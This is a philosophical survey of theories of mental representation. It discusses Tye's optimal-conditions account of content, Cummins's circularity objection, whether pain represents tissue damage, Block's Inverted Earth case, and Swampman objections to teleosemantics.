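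Something similar is true of ordinary human eyes. Their cones let us see colors in daylight, and their rods let us see in dim light, but without color. Human eyes evolved to work both by day and at night, but a ripe tomato doesn't cause the same state in moonlight as it does in daylight. If moonlight is among the optimal conditions, the daylight state doesn't always occur under optimal conditions when something red is in view, so on Tye's account it doesn't represent red. Tye would presumably say that this state has its own optimal conditions, which include daylight and exclude moonlight. That is sensible, but he then has to explain how we find the right conditions for each state.

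Tye also needs a different standard of optimal conditions for creatures that nothing designed. A natural one is that the creature's states track what it needs. Suppose a replica goes into a certain state when there is water in front of it, and this state makes it drink when it is thirsty. We could then say that conditions are optimal for the replica, since its states track things that matter to it and guide it well. But this standard depends on how the creature uses its states, which is not part of the formula.

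### Causes and needs

Martínez calls Cutter and Tye's theory "a teleosemantics of sorts" because selection determines which conditions count as optimal. Tye agrees with Millikan that selection determines the relevant conditions, but he then asks what would cause the state in those conditions, while Millikan asks what the state's user needed in order to succeed.

The animal's hearing evolved in places where leaves rustle, sometimes because of a predator and more often because of the wind. In those conditions a rustle sets off the alarm state R whether or not a predator made it. The formula therefore implies that R doesn't represent a predator, although the predator explains why running was worthwhile. It likewise implies that the kimu's state B represents red, since red things cause B and the absence of snorf doesn't.

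Neander would agree about both cases, but on her theory what a state represents depends on what selection favored a system for responding to, whereas on Tye's formula it depends only on what would cause the state. Suppose an insect has a state that occurs in daylight when, only when and because the light is polarized. The state is a by-product of how the insect's eye is built and has never affected the insect's survival. It represents polarized light on Tye's formula, but nothing on Neander's theory or Millikan's.

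One could object that this account counts too many states as representations. Cummins points out that exposure to ultraviolet light causes sunburn, but a sunburn doesn't represent the exposure. A covariation theory must therefore restrict itself to states with the right role in a cognitive system. Tye could say that only states of a system whose function is to detect things can represent, but then he needs functions to explain why a state represents anything, even if causes determine what it represents.

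Dretske's theory is closer to Tye's than it looks. Dretske said that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but Cummins observes in *Covariance II* that Dretske also required the state to covary with what it represents under optimal conditions. Dretske rules out unwanted contents, such as a change in temperature, on the grounds that the covariation would fail even in those conditions, and this argument does not appeal to functions.

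### What happens when conditions are bad

To answer Fodor's two questions about tree rings, Tye has to explain why a state should keep its content when conditions are bad and why the good conditions are not part of what it represents.

The second question is hard to answer. If the light is good in all optimal conditions, then in those conditions the walker is in S if and only if there is a dog, and also if and only if there is a dog in good light. The biconditional doesn't determine which of these S represents. The word "because" doesn't obviously help, since the light is one of the causes of S. But if S represented a dog in good light, it would be false at dusk even when there was a dog, which seems wrong.

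The best answer is that a state represents something whose presence or absence affects whether the state occurs under optimal conditions. S occurs when a dog is present and stops when the dog leaves. The light is good whether or not S occurs, so it can't explain why S occurs now and didn't a minute ago. Shea and Bergman gave much the same reply to the question of why a beaver's slap doesn't represent oxygen.

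The answer doesn't work for conditions that vary. In *Another Look at Representationalism About Pain*, Tye compares a pain to the column of mercury in a thermometer, whose height normally tracks the temperature of the air. But in a tube open to the air, the height also depends on air pressure. What the column tracks therefore depends on whether we hold temperature or pressure constant, so we in effect choose the content when we choose the conditions.

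Perception often avoids this problem by compensating for the varying condition. The light that reaches your eye from a tomato depends on the tomato's surface and on the sunlight falling on it, which changes during the day. Your visual system partly corrects for the change, so your experience depends mainly on the surface across a wide range of lighting. Tye then doesn't have to hold the sunlight constant to conclude that the experience represents the surface. Where a system doesn't compensate, though, he needs a reason to hold one factor constant and let the other vary.

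Tye gives tracking representationalists a good, if unusual, reason to think that the content of experience stays the same when conditions are bad. He notes that someone who has lost a leg can feel a pain in it that is indistinguishable from a pain in a real leg. If phenomenal character is content, the two pains must have the same content, even though one of them occurs in conditions that are far from optimal. This doesn't explain why the content stays the same, and it doesn't apply to states that aren't conscious. For that, Tye seems to need a shared function, which is what Fodor suggested for the tree rings. The design reading of "optimal" provides one, since a detecting system has the same function at dusk as at noon.

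### Specifying optimal conditions without circularity

Cummins argues that nobody can say what the optimal conditions are without already knowing what the state represents. He wrote before Tye's theory appeared, but the definition he attacks is almost the same as Tye's. He imagines a machine called LOCKE, which has a television camera and punches a card for whatever the camera picks up. On that definition, a pattern of holes represents a cat if the pattern would occur when, only when and because there is a cat in front of the machine, provided the machine is working properly and the circumstances are ideal.

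A system can work properly and still misrepresent things. In an Ames room, whose corners aren't square, people in opposite corners appear to have the wrong heights. The viewer's visual system hasn't broken down, but it relies on the corners being square to work out the heights. So the definition has to mention ideal circumstances as well as proper working. The obvious way to define these, as the circumstances in which the machine succeeds, is circular, because success here means representing a cat when there is one, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

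One could instead list conditions such as good lighting and a suitable distance. Cummins replies that the list would have to include a lot of stored knowledge. According to computational psychology, a visual system infers what is in front of it from the image it receives, using stored knowledge of how things produce images. If this knowledge were "a pack of lies", the system would be unreliable even in good light. Knowledge consists of representations, so the definition is circular again.

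Fodor suggested in 1987 that the theorist needn't describe how a reliable connection works, as long as there is one. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid that people once thought made things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition may pick something out, but it doesn't explain what caloric is.

Tye has a better answer, which combines the design reading of "optimal" with a limit on what experiences represent. We can describe the conditions in which human vision evolved without mentioning content, by giving the brightness of the light, the distances of objects and the kinds of surfaces. We can also explain "designed" without mentioning content, if it means only that the system helped its owners survive and reproduce. We can find the right conditions for each state in the same way. For example, cones hardly respond in moonlight, and we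 can discover this without knowing what their signals represent.

Tye doesn't think that being a cat is part of the phenomenal content of anyone's experience. An exact copy of a cat that belonged to another species would look just like a cat, so he concludes that experience represents only qualities such as color, shape and texture. This limit matters because recognizing a cat takes far more knowledge than detecting a color. Cummins considers a theory that begins with simple features like these, which a system can detect without stored knowledge, but he rejects it because the theorist would then have to build the concept of a cat out of them. Tye can apply his formula to simple features and leave concepts to another theory.

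This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but not all of Cummins's objections. The illusion in the Ames room concerns size, which is a fairly simple quality. Any brain with limited time and memory has to take shortcuts, like treating corners as square or objects as rigid, and these were only roughly right even where our eyes evolved. We can't remove the resulting errors by imagining a brain without limits, because that brain would run a completely different program. A pendulum without friction, by contrast, has a period that still depends on its length in the same way. So there may be no conditions in which an actual visual state occurs if and only if some p is the case.

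Tye could exclude from his optimal conditions the occasions when a shortcut failed. If he excludes them because the system was wrong, his definition is circular. He can avoid the circularity by excluding them because they contributed nothing to the survival of the system's owners, but then his optimal conditions become very similar to Millikan's Normal conditions. He could instead weaken "if and only if" to "more reliably than anything else", but that would make his theory statistical. So Tye probably has to borrow from one of the other accounts.

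### What pain tracks

Pain is a difficult case for Tye because many people don't think it represents anything. Colin McGinn wrote that we distinguish a visual experience from what it is an experience of, but make no such distinction for pain. The chapter *Pain and representation* credits David Armstrong and George Pitcher with an early proposal to the contrary, that pain is a form of perception.

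Tye points out that pains can mislead. A problem in the heart can cause a pain in the left arm, and the person may rub the arm although nothing is wrong with it. A phantom limb pain seems to be in a part of the body that doesn't exist. These mistakes make sense if a pain represents something as happening at a certain place.

This view also explains why putting a painful fingertip in your mouth doesn't give you a pain in your mouth. On Tye's account, saying that the pain is in your fingertip means that your experience represents damage there. The experience doesn't represent damage to your mouth, even when your finger is in it.

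Tye thinks pains represent tissue damage because they normally track it. Different kinds of pain represent different kinds of damage. A twinge represents mild, brief damage, and a stabbing pain represents sudden damage in a region shaped something like a dagger. The sufferer doesn't need the concept of a dagger, or of tissue damage, to have these experiences.

Gray argues that Tye's own formula gives a different answer. If someone holds a candle near your forearm, your arm begins to hurt before the heat damages your skin. The pain starts when nociceptors, the receptors for very strong stimuli, respond to the heat. Conditions seem to be optimal, and you feel this pain if and only if, and because, something extremely intense is acting on your arm, so that is what the pain represents. Gray adds that a warning before an injury is more useful than a report after one. He extends the account to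 some pains that begin inside the body, such as those you feel when you sit awkwardly and one part of your body presses too hard on another.

Cutter and Tye write of "damage or disturbance", and one could say that heat disturbs the skin before burning it. Gray answers that nociceptors respond directly to the stimulus. But the activation of the nociceptors is an even nearer cause, and it covaries with the pain at least as well. Gray denies that pain represents this activation, partly because a tracking representationalist wants pain to represent something bad, while the activation protects us. That may be a good reason to prefer a more distant cause, but the formula doesn't include it.

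An hour after the candle has burned you, your arm still hurts. Gray thinks some pain after an injury may be misrepresentation and much of the rest is also a response to intense stimuli. If he is wrong, and the pain during the burn and the pain afterwards both occur in optimal conditions, then neither intense heat nor damage is present in exactly the cases where there is pain. Tye could narrow the conditions to include only bodies that are already injured, or Gray could narrow them to exclude such bodies. As with the mercury, the choice of conditions would then determine what pain represents. The design reading doesn't help much, because natural selection presumably shaped the pain system both to prevent injuries and to protect injured parts while they healed.

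### Why pain is unpleasant

Representing damage at a certain place doesn't explain why pain is unpleasant, and a person can feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Surgeons sometimes performed prefrontal leukotomies, operations that cut connections in the frontal lobes, on people with severe pain that nothing else relieved. Afterwards the patients typically said they still had the pain but no longer minded it. Tye accepts their reports and concludes that their experiences represented damage without representing it as bad, whereas a normal pain does both.

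In Cutter and Tye's version, a person's pain represents, roughly, that there is a disturbance of a certain type at a certain place and that it is bad for the person to a certain degree. This raises a problem, because under their formula a state can represent badness only if it occurs because something is bad. They reply that being bad for someone necessarily goes together with being apt to harm them, and that aptness to harm can affect what happens in the brain. On their view, to harm someone is to stop some system in the person from performing its functions.

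Pautz doubts that aptness to harm causes pain in the way the formula requires. He imagines someone with a small lesion of a kind that usually does little harm. Dangerous bacteria happen to be nearby and are likely to infect it, so this lesion is apt to do great harm. The person would still feel the same mild pain. The lesion causes the pain, just as the redness of things caused the detector to beep, and the degree of harm makes no difference in this case. It explains only why people have a pain system that responds mildly to such lesions.

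Martínez at first suggested that Cutter and Tye could exclude the bacteria case by calling its conditions nonoptimal. Pautz answered that this wouldn't help, because to find out why a state occurred in optimal conditions, we have to ask what would have happened in slightly different conditions, whether or not those are optimal too. Martínez agreed. Tye could drop "because" from his account and require only a correlation, but then the detector would represent radioactivity as much as redness.

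Martínez's own objection concerns Fred, who feels pain without unpleasantness because he has taken morphine. On Cutter and Tye's view, Fred's state represents the damage correctly but misrepresents how bad it is. Martínez argues that conditions would therefore have to be optimal for representing damage but not for representing badness. This is impossible if both contents have the same optimal conditions. They probably do, because the ability to detect cuts evolved in environments where cuts were nearly always bad.

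As it stands, the argument has a gap, because a state can be accurate in conditions that aren't optimal. The walker's state is accurate at dusk if the animal happens to be a dog. So Fred may still be right about the damage even if conditions are bad for both parts of his experience.

But Martínez's point about cuts raises a more serious problem. If damage is nearly always bad in optimal conditions, a state that covaries with damage there also covaries with damage that is bad. Only the "because" requirement can then explain why one part of the experience has the content "damage" and the other has the content "bad". If Pautz is right, that requirement selects damage for both parts, and nothing represents badness. Cutter and Tye would have to find a brain state that varies with the degree of harm when the physical damage stays the same.

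Millikan's theory can include badness much more easily. The mechanism that makes us rest a sprained ankle helped our ancestors because using the ankle would have made the injury worse, and it doesn't matter for the theory whether this danger caused the pain. Martínez prefers the view that the unpleasantness of pain is a kind of command, and Colin Klein thinks pain consists entirely of commands, such as not to move the ankle. Tye's formula couldn't explain the content of commands, because they aren't accurate or inaccurate.

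## A move to a world with inverted colours

The problem that made Tye stop relying on a person's present environment comes from a thought experiment about a planet called Inverted Earth.

Everything on Inverted Earth has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow, grass is red and ripe tomatoes are green. People there also use colour words the other way round, so they are right to call their yellow sky "blue", which is their word for yellow.

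### From Harman to Block

Harman invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to illustrate his theory that the color the sky looks to you depends on the color it has where you normally live. As Bartlett recounts, Harman imagined an inhabitant of the planet who puts on lenses that turn every color into its complement and wears them until she has adapted completely. When she looks up, her brain is in the same state as the brain of someone on Earth looking at a blue sky. Harman thought her sky still wouldn't look blue to her, because in her normal circumstances that state goes with a different color. He expected people to adapt to such lenses as they do to real ones that turn the world upside down. Those are disorienting at first, but after a while things seem normal.

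Ned Block used the planet against theories like Harman's in his 1990 paper "Inverted Earth". Scientists knock out a woman on Earth, put the lenses in her eyes, and take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces her counterpart. They also change her body's pigments so that it looks normal to her. The lenses cancel out the inverted colours, so she notices no difference and, unlike the wearer in Harman's example, has nothing to get used to. Her neighbours agree with her that the sky is "blue".

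Block's argument runs as follows:

1. After enough years, the traveler's experience of the sky represents it as yellow, as her neighbors' experiences do.
2. What it is like for her to look at the sky never changes.
3. So her experience of the sky on Earth and her experience of the sky many years later have the same phenomenal character but different contents.
4. So phenomenal character is not content.

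The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* quotes an analogy that Block used to support premise 1. Suppose you can recognize Margaret Thatcher, and Inverted Earth has a twin Thatcher. When you first see the twin and think "That's Thatcher", you are wrong. But after you have seen only the twin for years, your thought comes to be about her, so it is true. Premise 2 relies on the traveler's report that nothing has changed, and on the idea that people notice changes in their experience that are large and fast enough.

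A defender of representationalism could retreat to the weaker claim that content determines phenomenal character without being identical to it. Macpherson (2005), in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, points out that the case threatens this claim too. If premise 1 is true, the traveller's later experience of the sky represents yellow, as her experience of bananas did on Earth. But the sky still doesn't look to her the way those bananas did, so experiences with the same colour content differ in phenomenal character.

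The story may not be possible for people with ordinary human eyes. We can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so swapping every colour for its complement would merge some shades, and the traveller might notice. Block replied that there could be creatures much like us whose colour vision lacks this irregularity. A theory of experience should apply to them as well.

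### Whether the content changes, and when

The three accounts disagree about premise 1. Bain (2007, *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*) states all three in one formula much like our schema. He finds that the content of the traveler's experience changes only if typical circumstances fix that content.

Call the brain state that a blue sky used to cause in the traveler her "sky state". On Earth, she was in this state when she saw something blue. With the lenses in, she is in it when she sees something yellow. Suppose she moves on her thirtieth birthday and is in the sky state equally often in every year of her life. If a state represents whatever has caused it most often, the date when her sky state comes to represent yellow depends on which years we count.

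If we count her whole life, blue stays ahead until she has spent as long on Inverted Earth as she did on Earth, so the content changes when she is 60. If we count only the last ten years, it changes after five years, when she is 35. The table shows what happens if a color has to account for 90% of the occurrences instead of a bare majority.

| Period counted | Age at which yellow becomes the majority cause | Age at which yellow reaches 90% |
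|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 60 | 300 |
| Last ten years | 35 | 39 |
| Last year | 30½ | Nearly 31 |

If we count over her whole life, blue's share falls below 90% when she is 33. Under the stricter requirement, her sky state would then represent neither color for the rest of her life.

Usher's cause condition, which asks how reliably each color triggers the state, also puts the change in content at age 60 if we count her whole life. Suppose she saw three blue things for every yellow one on Earth, and therefore sees three yellow things for every blue one on Inverted Earth. By the time she is 60, each color has triggered the state on 75% of the occasions when she saw it, and after that yellow triggers it more reliably. Which years to count is the reference-class problem again, and the facts of her life don't settle it. If we counted everyone on Earth as well, her few decades would hardly affect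 the totals and the content would never change.

On Dretske's account, the content doesn't change. He holds that an experience represents what it indicates when the sensory system works as natural selection designed it to. The traveler's ancestors lived under a blue sky, so even after fifty years, the state she is in when she looks at the sky still represents blue and misrepresents the sky's actual color.

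This answer holds only if evolution alone gives the state its function. Many teleosemanticists think learning can do so too, and the traveler's sky state has been guiding her successfully among yellow things for decades. If new successes can give a brain state a new function, hers might have acquired one. Dretske avoids this result by holding that evolution fixes how things look to us, while learning can change what we believe about them.

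Tye's mature account also implies that the traveler misperceives colors for as long as she wears the lenses. Tye says conditions aren't optimal for a normal human with inverting lenses in her eyes. Without them, blue things would cause her sky state.

With the lenses, she can pick ripe fruit and match colours as well as her neighbours can, so if "optimal" meant only the conditions in which her eyes serve her best, it wouldn't obviously exclude the lenses. Tye therefore needs the design reading of "optimal". Bain imagines a species like ours whose corneas have an extra natural layer identical to the lenses. Because they evolved with this layer, it is a normal part of their eyes, and removing it would be the interference. He concludes that on all three accounts they see red things as red, even though red things put their brains in the state that green things cause in us.

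*On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* (2018) supports Tye and Dretske's answer by arguing that the lenses prevent a new arrival from seeing the colors of objects, and that it is implausible that time alone could fix this. Harman's comparison with upside-down lenses doesn't answer this argument. People who adapt to those lenses presumably do so because something changes in their brains, but no similar change has to happen in Block's traveler.

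### Memories that change too

If typical circumstances do fix content, though, and phenomenal character is content, then the sky must stop looking blue to the traveler and come to look yellow. It seems she would notice this change.

Tye spent nearly twelve pages of his 2000 book on a possible explanation of why she wouldn't notice a difference, and Lycan defended a similar one. On this view, what her memories represent depends on her present environment as well. When she is 65, she remembers the sky of her childhood and says that it looked "blue", a word that by now means yellow when she uses it. Her memory therefore represents the old sky as having looked yellow. The sky looks yellow to her now, and she seems to remember that it always did, so she finds no difference.

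Block objected that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it presupposes that what a memory is like depends on the environment. Bain replies that the assumption is fair here. Block had challenged representationalists to explain how the traveler could make such a mistake if their theory were true, so they may use the theory in their answer.

Bartlett has a better objection, which is that the defense shows at most that she wouldn't notice if the sky came to look yellow, and gives us no reason to think that it does. He thinks Harman's side should give one, because Inverted Earth was supposed to do for experience what Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth did for thought. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, which Putnam called XYZ. Many philosophers agree that people there who say "water" are talking about XYZ, even if they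 can't distinguish it from water. But few people who hear about Inverted Earth conclude that the sky would come to look different without anyone noticing.

Bartlett's objection stands even if surprising consequences are acceptable in a theory we have other reasons to accept. Tye and Harman have another argument for identifying phenomenal character with content, the one about Eloise and her tree, but it doesn't favor typical circumstances over Dretske's evolutionary function or Tye's optimal conditions. Someone who accepts that argument can still say that the sky goes on looking blue.

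Tye also appealed to evidence that remembering an image is more like making a sketch than taking out an old photograph. The traveller's present concepts might therefore alter the colours she recalls. Bartlett points out that this makes her mistake likely but not inevitable. Someone with a photographic memory might notice the change and say "Tomatoes look different now." Something in her body would have to explain this remark, which would suggest that a change inside her had changed her experience. On Harman's theory, the way things look to her can change without any relevant change inside her.

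### Halfway between blue and yellow

Tye finally gave up the defense because he couldn't explain what the traveler's experience would be like during the change. If we count causes over her whole life, yellow's share rises from 49% when she is 59 to 51% when she is 61. It would be very strange if so small a difference made the sky go from looking blue to looking yellow to her overnight.

If the change is gradual, the sky must look some way to her in between. It can't look green, because green things haven't been causing her sky state on either planet. The state therefore doesn't represent green, and on this view an experience can't be like seeing green unless it represents green. Perhaps the state represents "blue or yellow" for a time, but it is hard to say what that would be like, since nothing looks bluish and yellowish at once. The philosopher Bill Brewer suggested that the colours would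 fade to black, white and grey, but grey things haven't been causing the state either.

Bain offers a more promising answer. "Looks blue to her" may be vague in the way that "bald" is. A man losing his hair is for a time neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and nobody thinks he must have some third condition instead. Similarly, there may be years when the sky neither definitely looks blue to the traveler nor definitely fails to. This would not be surprising, since the word "typical" is vague. Bain adds that the same difficulty arises for a person who moves to Twin Earth, since her thoughts must change gradually from being about water to being about XYZ.

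The answer works well for thoughts. If someone has lived on Twin Earth for a few years, it doesn't seem to matter much if no fact settles which liquid she is thinking about. The answer is harder to accept for experience. Once we have counted the balding man's hairs, we know everything relevant about his head. But after we have counted the causes of the traveler's sky state, there still seems to be a further fact about how a clear sky looks to her, which the counts don't settle.

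Macpherson's example of a frequent flyer makes the difficulty worse. The flyer travels back and forth between the planets and wears the lenses only on Inverted Earth. Suppose she spends alternate weeks on each planet. Over her whole life, or any long period, blue and yellow would cause her sky state about equally often, so she would be permanently halfway. Bain's answer then implies that there would never be a fact about whether the sky looked blue or yellow to her, although she would say every day that it looked the same as the day before.

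The theorist could use a much shorter period, so that the content switches soon after each landing. But then her memories would have to switch too, or she would notice the change. Macpherson supposes she makes a short trip while picturing the sky she has just left. The colour in her mental picture would have to change suddenly while she was attending to it, and she would have to miss the change. Tye himself thought this couldn't happen within a single setting.

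Bain replies that she would misremember her earlier mental picture, just as she misremembers the sky. If she also compared her memories of the pictures, she would misremember those, and so on until she reached something she formed no judgment about. This reply is consistent, but the only reason to believe she makes any of these mistakes is that the theory requires them.

### What she sees and what she believes

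Even Dretske and Tye think that the traveler's *beliefs* about color change. After many years among her new neighbors, her word "blue" means what theirs does, so when she says "The sky is blue", she expresses the true belief that it is yellow. Dretske and Tye accept this because of arguments like Putnam's and Tyler Burge's. Burge held that what a person thinks depends partly on how the people around her use words.

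Macpherson argues that this combination has an unacceptable result. Suppose the traveler has been on Inverted Earth for forty years. On Dretske's and Tye's accounts, the sky still looks blue to her. When asked how it looks, she says "It looks blue", but by "blue" she now means yellow. She therefore believes that the sky looks yellow to her, and she is wrong about what her own current experience is like. People make small mistakes about their experiences, but it is hard to believe that someone could confuse looking blue with looking yellow every time she saw the sky.

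One might reply that "It looks blue" means only that it looks the way blue things usually look to the speaker. If her word "blue" means yellow, this would be true, since yellow things usually look that way to her. Macpherson answers with the example of a man who lives alone for years in a room where everything keeps changing color, while a series of lenses compensates so that each thing goes on looking its usual color. He talks to other English speakers by radio. When he says that a tomato looks red to him, he seems to be right. But red things in that room cause this experience no more often than orange or green things do, so he would be wrong if he meant that the tomato looked the way red things usually look to him.

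The scientists could take a child to Inverted Earth after evolution or optimal conditions had settled the content of her experiences but before she knew any words. She would learn the local meaning of "blue" and make the same mistake as the traveller. So it doesn't help to say that a person's colour words keep the meaning they had in the community where she first learned to speak.

An account on which the content of experience shifts can also produce a mismatch between the traveler's words and her experience. Suppose her words take on their local meaning by age 40, but the content of her experience changes only at 60. For twenty years she would be wrong about how the sky looked. Bain also considers a version in which Inverted Earth has no inhabitants. Her experiences would still shift, but she would have no neighbors whose usage could change the meaning of her words.

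Macpherson says an externalist can keep the contents of experience and belief matched by letting the content of experiences determine the content of beliefs about color. On Dretske's and Tye's accounts, the traveler then still believes that the sky is blue and that it looks blue. She is wrong about the sky but right about her experience. On a shifting account, both contents change together. Macpherson thinks this departs too far from Putnam and Burge. Speaks disagrees, because traditional externalists claimed only that some contents depend on things outside a person, and they didn't have to explain all contents in the same way.

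Bain defends this approach for color. He suggests that having the concept of blue consists in being able to recognize blue things, and that what we can recognize depends on what our experiences represent. The concept of water is different because, unlike blue things, water could have a fake that fooled us even in perfect viewing conditions. So a traveler's thoughts about water might change with her surroundings while her thoughts about color continued to depend on her experience.

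This seems right for a kidnapped traveller who never learns what happened to her, though it means that she and her neighbours can all call the sky "blue" for fifty years while believing different things about its colour. In Block's later version of the story, she knows about the move and the lenses and decides to speak as the natives do. She then has no reason to trust her eyes about colour, and she can believe that the sky is yellow even though it looks blue, just as someone wearing pink glasses can know that snow is white. If Dretske and Tye are right about her experience, she should say in the local language, "The sky is blue, but it looks yellow to me."

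## A duplicate with no history

Block's traveler had human ancestors and had lived on Earth for years, so even the accounts that depend on history could be applied to her internal states. In 1987 Donald Davidson described someone with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference.

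Davidson thought there was one. Swampman can't recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and he means nothing by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson added that Swampman only needs time to build up the right causal connections with the world. Millikan had imagined a similar double in 1984 and had also denied that it would have beliefs or hopes, but her reason was that it had no evolutionary history. Critics of selected-function accounts turned the story into an objection:

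1. Swampman has thoughts and experiences with content as soon as he forms.
2. At that moment none of his states has a selected function, because natural selection, learning and similar processes played no part in producing him.
3. If content depends on selected functions, a creature whose states have no such functions has no states with content.
4. So content doesn't depend on selected functions.

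Premise 2 is part of the story, and most teleosemanticists accept premise 3. Two considerations support premise 1. First, if we saw Swampman go to the kitchen and fill a glass, we would say that he wanted water and believed it came from the tap. Second, many philosophers think that what a person feels at a given moment depends only on the state of his body at that moment. If they are right, a tomato looks red to Swampman, and that experience presumably has content.

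### What the three accounts imply

On Millikan's theory, Swampman's states have no content when he forms, and his organs have no functions. As Millikan remarks in *On Swampkinds* (1996), if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. But he might acquire some content fairly soon by learning. If turning a tap relieves his thirst and he turns taps more readily afterwards, the brain state that made him turn the tap begins to have a history of success.

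A statistical account needs occurrences to count, and at first there aren't any. Suppose a fox at dusk is the first thing to set off Swampman's state S, which dogs used to cause in Davidson. On the most-frequent version, S then represents a fox, because a fox was present every time S occurred. After he has met two dogs, S represents a dog. A theorist could get a steadier answer by counting what happens to humans in general, but Millikan objects that Swampman isn't human, so what is normal for humans need not be normal for him.

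The theorist could also count merely possible encounters. S would then represent dogs from the start, because dogs would set it off if Swampman met them. Millikan replies that nobody has said which possible encounters count. If we allow all of them, they include mechanical rabbits, friends in perfect disguise and apples that growers have bred to be oblong and orange. If we allow only those that will really happen, Swampman may have concepts that he applies once or twice in his life, and wrongly. Allowing only those that take place in conditions normal for human life, such as ordinary air pressure and some daylight, would still include encounters at a magicians' convention. With Davidson himself, we could look instead at the conditions in which he developed each concept, but Swampman hasn't developed any.

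This is a serious problem for concepts such as "apple" or "my wife", but less so for simple qualities. This is because red surfaces would affect Swampman's eyes differently from green ones in a wide range of ordinary lighting, and we needn't say exactly where the range ends.

Tye applies his formula only to simple qualities like these, and it concerns what would happen in optimal conditions, so Swampman's states could have content from the start, depending on what "optimal" means. If optimal conditions are those a system evolved to work in, Swampman has none, and his states lack content. Because Tye identifies phenomenal character with content, Swampman would then feel nothing when he stubbed his toe. If optimal conditions are those in which a creature thrives, he could feel what Davidson would have felt.

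### Whether a thinking Swampman is possible

Millikan and Neander reject premise 1. They accept that we naturally credit Swampman with thoughts but hold that we are wrong to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this reply with the comparison to water that Millikan uses for functions. People in 1700 could easily have supposed that there might be water that wasn't H₂O, but this was never possible. Similarly, if having thoughts consists partly in having a certain history, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible, even though a being who behaves just like Davidson is possible. Neander also explains why we make the mistake. Selection has produced everything in nature that is as intricate as an eye, so we assign a function to whatever looks like an eye without asking where it came from.

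Millikan supports the comparison with her account of real kinds. A real kind is a group whose members resemble one another for a reason, so we can learn about many of them by studying a few. Humans form a real kind because they inherit their genes from earlier humans and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, since they have the same inner structure. By examining Swampman, we could find out that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which we couldn't find out by examining other people.

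But Millikan argues that no real kind narrower than physical objects in general includes both Swampman and humans. Humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. This gives us a reason to expect Swampman to salivate, but nothing about human beings causes him to. And if we defined a kind by physical resemblance to some possible human, we could change its members one molecule at a time until we reached elephants and the Eiffel Tower. She concludes that human psychology, which studies humans as a historical kind, does not apply to Swampman's states.

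This reply shows that our first reaction to Swampman can't refute the theory by itself. However, chemists accept that water is H₂O because its molecular structure explains how it freezes, boils and dissolves salt. If history is the hidden nature of thought in the same way, it should explain comparable facts about thinkers, yet Swampman's present brain seems to explain everything he does.

The reply is also harder to accept for pain than for thought. A liquid can seem to be water without being water, but if Swampman's toe seems to him to hurt, it presumably does hurt. Neander and Papineau can accept that he feels pain, because they think a creature can be conscious even if none of its states has content. Dretske takes phenomenal character to be a kind of content, so he denies that Swampman is conscious.

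### Papineau's reply and the first mutants

Papineau grants that premise 1 may be true but denies that it matters. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, so an imaginary Swampman is no more relevant to it than an imaginary molecule is to chemistry. Real Swampmen would be relevant, though we could perhaps explain away a few, as chemists might have decided that some rare liquid wasn't water after all. If there were many, Papineau says, the theory would be false.

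Some critics think the theory can't be this modest. Schulte argues that teleosemantics was supposed to explain what having a thought consists in, and that it can't consist in having a history if there could be thoughts without one. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that Papineau's version turns into a form of functionalism, on which a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes. We would then learn from history only which states happen to play that role in our world.

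Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that there have been many real Swampmen. At some point a mutation gave a primitive animal a new state R, which occurred when a certain thing was nearby and made the animal respond in a useful way. The animal's offspring inherited R and behaved exactly as their parent did. On a selected-function account, R has content in the offspring, because by then it has a short history of success, but R had no content in the parent. Every kind of representation must have had a first owner, so there have been many such animals. Peters adds that gradual evolution doesn't avoid the problem, because even if the first representation differed only slightly from what came before it, some animal had it first.

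If R represented nothing in the parent, selection can't have favored it for representing anything. This doesn't undermine the teleosemantic account, because R could correlate with something useful before it had the function of doing so, just as the first heart pumped blood before pumping was its function.

The example is weak mainly because we have little reason to say that R represents anything in the first mutant. We credit Swampman with thoughts because he talks, makes plans and seems to remember his friends. A simple animal with one new reflex does none of this, so a teleosemanticist can easily deny that R has content in the parent. She may also be able to argue that R does have content, since an older mechanism might have produced it and given it a derived function, like that of the new pattern on Millikan's chameleon.

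Peters has a stronger argument against people who combine teleosemantics with the view that phenomenal character is content. They must say that the first animal with a state like our pain felt nothing, although it pulled away from danger just as its offspring did when they felt pain. He concludes that on this view consciousness makes no difference to what animals do. That doesn't quite follow, because different causes can have the same effect. But on this view the only relevant difference between parent and offspring is their history. A vending machine accepts a perfect forgery as well as a genuine banknote because it responds to the paper and ink, not to where the note was printed. Similarly, if pain differs from the parent's state only in its history, it is hard to see how its being painful could make anyone pull away from a fire.

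### Functions without a past

Some theorists keep the link between content and function but define "function" differently. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A state that directly guides action represents that there is a dog, for example, if carrying this information would contribute to fitness. The definition doesn't mention the past, so Swampman's states can have content from the moment he appears. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. He adds that a sensory state represents something if the system that produces the state has the function of making it carry information about that thing, and the state can guide behavior accordingly.

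The standard criticism of non-historical functions, made against Cummins's view, is that they leave no room for malfunction. If a heart's function is only what it can do now, a damaged heart isn't failing at anything, and by the same reasoning a state can't misrepresent by failing to do what it is supposed to do.

Nanay's definition seems to escape this criticism, because pumping *would* help the owner of a damaged heart. But the definition appears to allow too many functions. Swampman would benefit if his state S carried information about which strangers meant to rob him, but it doesn't follow that S represents robbers. Nanay would have to exclude far-fetched possibilities like this one, and he would then face Millikan's question about which possibilities count.

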